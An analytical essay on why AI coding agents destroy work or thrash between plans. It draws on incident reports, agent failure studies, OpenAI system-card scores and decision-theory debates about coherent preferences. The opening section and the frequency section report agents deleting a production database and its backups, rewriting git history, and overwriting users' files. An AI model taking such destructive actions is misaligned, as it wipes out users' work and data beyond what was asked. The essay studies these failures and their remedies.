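A backup gives much less protection when the agent can change or delete it. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, buildersitch describes an agent that rewrote a project's history and left only 7 of about 32 commits. The rewrite also changed the backup branch, and buildersitch had to recover the code from the agent's session logs. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that in April 2026 a single call by an agent deleted the live database and backups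 of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user says that Codex replaced months of local work with old code from the repository. Searches of git's records, the editor's history and the disk found nothing useful, and the user seems to have recovered nothing. The post is good evidence of a loss but not of why the agent overwrote the files.

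### When a run can no longer succeed

An attempt can also become unrecoverable without any destroyed work. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs by command-line agents on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, covering seven models and three kinds of agent software. Two people reviewed each of the 1,184 failed runs, starting from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. They marked three points:

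- The decisive error is the mistake that determined the eventual failure, judged in hindsight.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- The first visible sign is the first output that shows something has gone wrong.

Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. In 39% of failed runs, the agent could not recover at any step after the decisive error.

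Lock-in means that the agent did not recover, even if it could have. In one run, the agent failed to enter the project's repository and built a website in the wrong folder. It found out at step 23, when git reported that the folder was not a repository. The pages still existed, and copying them to the right place would probably have taken a step or two. The annotators still put lock-in at step 6, because the agent never corrected its mistake.

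After lock-in, 82% of failed runs continued instead of stopping quickly. Runs in which the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem or repeated the same approach made up 39% of failed runs but 68% of steps after lock-in. Under pass-or-fail scoring, these steps lose no reward because the run would have failed anyway.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one mistake. Recovery attempts took a median of 5 steps when they worked and 12 when they failed. An unsuccessful repair can go on until the agent gives up, so this difference doesn't show that longer repairs cause failure. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap must come from timing, because in failed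 runs the first visible signal often appeared only after lock-in.

Zhao and colleagues attribute 31% of decisive errors to a false premise, such as an agent's belief that it is in the right folder. Grigorev's agent made the same kind of error about its state file. Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out, so their study can't measure how often agents failed because they ran out of time while undoing their own work.

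### Disposable containers and lasting machines

Terminal-Bench runs each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and its tests check only the final state. Coding agents commonly train in similar containers, which the trainer discards after each attempt. The table shows what an agent would lose under pass-or-fail scoring if it destroyed various things, and what a user would lose.

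| What the agent destroys | Reward lost in training | Loss on a user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| A file that the tests need | All of it, unless the agent rebuilds the file in time | The file, or the time to rebuild it |
| Uncommitted edits that no test reads | None | The edits, perhaps permanently |
| Backups, while the live data survives | None, unless a test looks for them | Nothing at first, everything if the live data later fails |
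| Its own work, which it then redoes in time | None | Tokens and waiting time |

If a trainer turned Grigorev's cleanup into a task and tested only whether the duplicates were gone, an agent that also destroyed the course platform would pass. The agent would fail if a second test queried the course database, and training could then discourage the mistake.

Even a thorough set of tests covers only one attempt. The next attempt starts from a fresh copy, so the agent never has to work with the damage it did earlier. On a user's machine, the agent may later need a file it deleted.

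An agent could carry habits from disposable containers over to real machines. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that careless behaviour may come from a model's mistaken belief that it is in a toy environment. But when OpenAI simulated real use, it found very little reasoning about grading or monitoring, so explicit beliefs like this probably don't explain most accidents, though a habit could still carry over without such reasoning.

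### Rewarding agents for protecting a user's work

Developers can add the missing penalty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

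For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also trained agents to undo their own changes after long attempts while leaving simulated user work alone. Scores in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) run from 0 to 1. The last two rows come from a harder test with long attempts.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
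| Reverted its work perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserved the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first measure but got worse on the other two. Learning to leave a user's edits alone during a task apparently did not teach it to distinguish those edits from its own when undoing work. The model also preserved less of the user's work, so a tendency to avoid reverting anything can't fully explain the results. GPT-5.5 did much better, but the models differ in other ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the new training.

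Neither kind of training penalises thrashing. The first protects someone else's work, and the second makes an agent better at undoing its own.

### Checkpoints and undo tools

A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent or the user can return to. Cursor stores its checkpoints separately from git, according to its staff in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, so a bad git command won't necessarily destroy them. Grigorev set up backups outside Terraform's control and a daily test that restores one of them. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, which prevents a repeat but doesn't make the agent more careful.

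Zhao and colleagues had another model read unfinished runs and judge whether they had already locked in. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in, so an agent that saved a checkpoint only when something looked wrong would usually save it too late. The agent would also need to go back further than its last action, because the first visible sign typically came about ten steps after the decisive error.

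A good undo tool lowers the thrashing loss. Suppose a mistaken change takes five steps and reversing it by hand takes another five. In the exponential example with a budget of 60 steps, the agent loses 0.032 of its expected reward. If it can restore a checkpoint in one step, it wastes six steps instead of ten and loses 0.017. Training would then penalize the same habit about half as much, so an agent trained with checkpoints might change its mind more often.

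There is little direct evidence that an undo tool makes needless reversals more common. Hua and colleagues found that their agents succeeded less often without training in how to go back, but this tested a skill rather than the effect of having an undo tool. Researchers could test that effect by training the same agent with and without checkpoints, then removing the checkpoints and counting reversals in both versions.

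### How often it happens

Incident reports are good evidence that agents destroy work, and the best ones are good evidence of how it happens, but they are poor evidence of how often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI described the home-directory deletions as extremely rare and put the number of cases at "a handful". Calculating a rate also requires the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, and people rarely write about those. People also sometimes blame the wrong program. For example, Cursor's staff attributed one user's missing changes to an apparent bug in the editor's internal operations and said that the changes should be recoverable.

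OpenAI estimated how often destructive behaviour occurs by replaying parts of its own coding sessions with newer models and simulated tools. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), citing OpenAI's preview system card, gives rates of 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, or about one case in 5,300 and one in 33,000. These figures include more than agents undoing their own work, so the rate for that alone must be lower. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour of all kinds in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks.

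Such rare events provide little training signal, even if the tests catch every one. If each attempt had a 0.019% chance of a destructive action, only about one in 660 groups of eight attempts would contain any. OpenAI's simulated user makes conflicting edits common during training, so that the model encounters the dangerous situation often enough to learn from it.

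## Whether a penalty on thrashing produces stable preferences

If thrashing lowers the reward often enough to affect training, the updates make attempts without thrashing more likely, regardless of why the agent didn't thrash. The agent might have stable preferences, but it could also keep its circular preferences and learn to avoid acting on them.

In the date program with a budget of 35 steps, the agent with circular preferences among libraries A, B and C fails because it wastes ten steps on swapping. Any of these changes would let it pass:

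- It comes to rank the libraries consistently, with A first.
- It forms a habit of finishing with the library it started with, even when another looks better.
- It writes a note that it has chosen A, and rereads the note when C starts to look better. This takes two extra steps.
- It submits as soon as its tests pass. This helps only if it would otherwise start swapping after the program already works.
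- The developers add a loop detector to the software around the model, which blocks a second change of library. The agent spends three steps moving to C and then has to stay there.

| What stops the swapping | Steps used | Reward | Preferences still circular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| Consistent ranking | 30 | 1 | No |
| Habit of keeping the first plan | 30 | 1 | Yes |
| Note of the decision | 32 | 1 | Yes |
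| Early submission | 30 | 1 | Yes |
| Loop detector | 33 | 1 | Yes |

If a group of eight attempts contained any mixture of the five remedies, every attempt would score 1 and the update would not reinforce any remedy over the others. Discounting the reward for each step separates some of them, but only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.995, an attempt earns 0.860 after 30 steps, 0.852 after 32 and 0.848 after 33. Even then, the consistent ranking earns exactly as much as the habit.

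### Which remedy training would strengthen

When several remedies earn the same reward, training favours the one the agent already uses most. Suppose the agent thrashes in 75% of its attempts and earns 0, and otherwise earns 1, by keeping its first plan out of habit (20%), relying on a note (4%) or ranking the libraries consistently (1%). The average reward is 0.25, so each remedy scores 0.75 above it. Under the rule that Mei and colleagues analysed, training pushes up the habit by 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 and the consistent ranking by 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, a 20-fold difference.

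One update to a real model changes many behaviours at once, so the model doesn't simply choose one remedy over the others. A consistent ranking might also help on tasks where the other remedies don't. Suppose that in 30% of tasks, the first library turns out to be unable to read one of the date formats. An agent that always keeps its first plan passes only 70% of the tasks, while one that changes library when a test fails can pass them all, since a single swap fits within the slack. Varied tasks can therefore select against always keeping the first plan, but they would not establish a consistent ranking, because an agent that writes down its reasons could also tell when a reason no longer holds.

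With a loop detector in place, the circular preferences lose the agent no reward, so training doesn't correct them. If the developers later run the model without the detector, the agent can start swapping again. The same could happen if an agent learned to depend on its notes and its software then stopped saving them.

To find out which remedy an agent had acquired, a developer could let it switch libraries without penalty before any work begins, starting it with A in some runs and with B or C in others. An agent that ranks A first should end with A every time. An agent that keeps its first plan out of habit should keep whichever library it was given, and an agent with circular preferences should switch whichever library it starts with. Deleting the notes partway through would show whether the agent's consistency depended on them.

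The developer would also have to vary the names and order of the libraries. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) inferred models' preferences from single-token choices between investments. The models were coherent about the economic content, but they often weighted identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions changed. An agent with this bias might seem to change its preference when only the names or order of the options had changed.

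### Simulations that set commitment directly

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, varied how readily simple agents reconsidered their plans. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes worth points appear and disappear, and also varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, while cautious ones reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent too much time planning. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time.

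A coding task usually changes little during an episode, which favours sticking to the plan. But a failed test can show that the plan was wrong from the start, and then the agent has as much reason to reconsider as if the task had changed.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, studied dithering, or rapid switching between goals. Their simulated animals had to eat and drink, and could groom each other and explore once they had enough energy. In the basic version, an animal started eating when its food energy fell below 200 units and stopped as soon as it reached 200 again. It left with at most 0.9 units to spare, enough for nine steps, but a trip to another source could take up to 212 steps.

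The remedy was a latch that kept an animal eating, once it had started, until it had a reserve of 10, 50 or 100 units. Rohlfshagen and Bryson counted productive actions (eating, drinking, grooming and exploring) over 5,000 steps, excluding steps spent searching and walking. Without a latch, the animals averaged 886 productive actions and never groomed or explored. A latch of 10 units raised the average only to 903, probably because that reserve lasts 100 steps, less than a long trip. The average was 2,824 with a latch of 50 units and 3,498 with 100.

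The researchers then interrupted the animals and forced them to leave their current source. An animal with a strict latch kept trying to fill its reserve even when that reserve was nearly full. An animal with a flexible latch rechecked its priorities after each interruption. The table shows productive actions with a latch of 100 units.

| Latch | No interruptions | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
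| Strict | 3,498 | 2,627 | 1,493 | 1,028 |
| Flexible | 3,498 | 3,195 | 2,906 | 2,666 |

In a second simulation, where food and water sources ran out and reappeared elsewhere, the totals were 903 without a latch, 2,131 with the strict latch and 2,697 with the flexible latch.

All these animals had the same priorities and differed only in when they stopped pursuing a goal, yet that difference nearly quadrupled the number of productive actions. This is good evidence that commitment can stop thrashing without changing an agent's preferences. But the researchers set the latches by hand, so we can't tell from this which remedy training would find. The animals also lost time on every unnecessary trip, whereas a coding agent with a generous budget may lose no reward from unnecessary work.

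### How often a language model should replan

Developers of language-model agents face a similar choice. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) contrasts agents that write a whole plan in advance with agents that think before each action. Planning in advance risks failed actions when the agent's assumptions are wrong, while thinking before each action requires more calls to the model.

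Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, told a language model to make a new plan every one, two, four, eight or more steps. They used two environments, a maze-like graph that the agent could see only in part and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In both, an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or never planning. They attribute part of the cost of frequent planning to instability, such as backtracking and switching between subgoals, and describe this cost as

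C = k × f × (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If an agent plans at every step and Q is 0.8, the cost is 0.2k. It can halve this by planning half as often or by raising Q to 0.9. Only better plans would require better judgement about the options, but both changes lower the cost equally.

Paglieri and colleagues penalise the tokens the agent uses for planning during training, but they don't calculate how much reward it loses through instability. They expect instability to lower the task reward by itself. The trained agents learned to follow their plans and replan when necessary, and they reached complex goals more consistently than agents trained without plans. This suggests that training can teach an agent when to reconsider, but the agent's preferences may not have become more stable, since planning less often could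 produce the same behaviour.

Replanning more often can also reduce backtracking. *PilotRL* (2025) tested an agent in BabyAI, a grid world where agents follow written instructions. When the agent updated its plan every five steps instead of every step, its success rate fell by 14.96%. It took an average of 24.5 steps when it updated every five steps, 18.2 when it updated every two, and fewer still when it updated at every step. The agent had trained with updates at every step, which probably put the other settings at a disadvantage. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every change of plan as thrashing. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists how long an agent should act before replanning as an open question and proposes counting wasted actions as well as successes.

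Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when an agent should keep a damaged plan. Repairing a plan is better than replacing it if

(planning cost saved) + σ × (changes avoided) > (quality lost),

where σ, the stability price, is the cost of each change to the plan. This cost arises when people have approved the plan or other agents rely on it. If planning costs nothing, the stability price is the only reason to keep a plan that is worse than a new one.

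Under a tight budget, the steps needed to redo work can act like a penalty on changing plans. Suppose the repaired plan is 3 percentage points less likely to succeed than a new plan, but the new plan would take 15 more steps. In the exponential example, the agent loses 0.056 of the expected reward to those extra steps when the budget is 60 steps, and 0.00005 when it is 200. It should therefore keep the repaired plan under the 60-step budget and start again under the 200-step budget. Training that rewarded the best choice in each case would teach the agent to stick with its plan when the budget is tight and revise it often when the budget is generous.

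Tewari also shows that when revisions are costly, an agent's best policy can be to continue with a plan it would never choose if starting fresh. Two agents that rank outcomes the same way can then prefer to keep different plans because they started differently. An observer could easily mistake this for inconsistent preferences.

### Circular preferences and missing preferences

An older debate concerns whether an agent needs coherent preferences to avoid losses. Grace, who argues that selection favours coherence, describes an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 and can't use the classes it paid extra for. Grace points out that an observer could invent a preference that makes this sequence sensible, such as a liking for talking to the gym's sales bot. Whether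 the assistant is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has. A training reward depends only on what the agent does, so it can influence those preferences only through their effects on behaviour.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems people usually cite in favour of coherence don't imply that incoherent agents lose anything. In the best known of these, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. One is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

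An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one gains an extra dollar. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead to losses. Suppose an agent has no preference between libraries A and B, or between B and an outdated version of A, but prefers the current version of A to the outdated one. Its preferences allow, but don't require, it to swap A for B and then B for the outdated version of A, so it could end up worse off. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the current version of A, the agent refuses the outdated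 one, which avoids the loss while keeping the gap.

The policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down, and it may forget if its software summarises the history. The policy also doesn't help an agent with circular preferences. Once the original library agent has turned down A, B and C, each is worse than one of the others, so the policy rules out all three. Thornley assumes that strict preferences are transitive, which excludes such cycles.

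A habit of keeping to the first plan would protect even the agent with circular preferences. Philosophers call it resolute choice when an agent carries out its original plan even though a later step goes against its preferences. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice as a way to escape money pumps, but an agent can earn reward through resolute choice whether or not such choice is rational.

### Could training fill the gaps?

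Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with certain gaps in its preferences does better if it fills them. In their example, John and David choose a pizza together, and each can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

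Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John sometimes gives up the first veto and David sometimes gives up the second. If they set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps in the pair's preferences are unstable, because the pair gains by committing to a more complete set. They add that the commitment could instead come from a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network.

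Thornley replies that this depends on a short-sighted rule under which the pair accepts a swap only if both members prefer the new pizza to the current one. A pair that looked ahead could accept anchovy in order to reach pepperoni, without acquiring any new preference. A short-sighted pair would not notice that it had missed pepperoni, so it would have no reason of its own to change. Thornley grants that training could still penalise the pair for missing pepperoni and might make gaps hard to preserve.

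Whether filling a gap helps also depends on which opportunities are common. Suppose that in half of all tasks, an agent can reach a better library only by choosing A first, and in the other half only by choosing B first. If a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p, it misses the improvement with probability

0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 0.5.

A fixed preference for A or B doesn't change this. If 60% of the tasks require B first, always choosing B lowers the probability to 0.4. An agent that looked ahead and saw the route could lower it to zero without a general preference between A and B.

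Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which swaps will become available. Thornley responded that an agent can assign probabilities to future swaps and plan with those. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley with formal proofs that an agent following a suitable planning rule can avoid plans that leave it worse off, even under uncertainty, without completing its preferences. An agent that is unaware of some options may come to act as if it had filled some gaps in its preferences, but only a limited number. The proofs show that such an agent is possible, but they don't establish whether training would produce one, and a fixed preference may be easier to learn than careful planning.

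### What changes when there is plenty of slack

A generous step budget removes most of the selection against circular preferences that Grace describes, at least in a reversible environment, though an agent might still revise them for its own reasons. Thornley's policy doesn't rule out thrashing here either. An agent with no preference between A and B can swap A for B and then go back to A. The second A is worse than the first only if the agent cares about the steps it lost. If it cares only about passing and has plenty of steps left, it can repeat the cycle without ever choosing something worse than what it turned down. An agent could therefore thrash even if its preferences were stable, including the gaps where it prefers neither option.

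The pressure Wentworth and Lorell describe can persist even with a large step budget, because it comes from missing a better result. Suppose library A fails a test that an improved version passes, but the agent can install the improved version only after moving the program to B. An agent that refuses to move to B will fail however many steps it has. Training can then favour a preference for B over the old version of A, or teach the agent to look ahead, and both earn the same reward. But if all three libraries pass the tests, pass-or-fail scoring gives the agent no reason to rank them.

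### How much inconsistent shoppers could lose

Economists have estimated how much money a trader could make from real people's inconsistent choices. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, studied two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households. They looked for cases where a household chose one basket of food when it could have afforded another, and later did the reverse.

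Suppose bread costs $2 and milk $1 in the first week, and a shopper buys four loaves and two bottles for $10. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two loaves and four bottles, again for $10. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8. A trader could buy each basket when it costs $8 and sell it to the shopper when it costs $10. The profit would be $4 on $20 of spending, so the money pump index is 20%.

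Of the 494 households, 396 made inconsistent choices. The index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 of an average $213 a month. Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained the violations, although their test tends to miss real inconsistency. The index is hard to calculate because 26 observations per household allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing the mean or median index is impractical for large datasets. Long agent logs would probably present the same problem.

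The households didn't lose the $12.80. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character" and use the index only to measure how inconsistent the choices were. An agent's training episode usually has no such trader, so the agent loses only the steps it uses for swapping. If swapping took 6% of its budget, the agent in the exponential example would lose about 0.01 of its expected reward with a budget of 60 steps and 0.00004 with a budget of 200.
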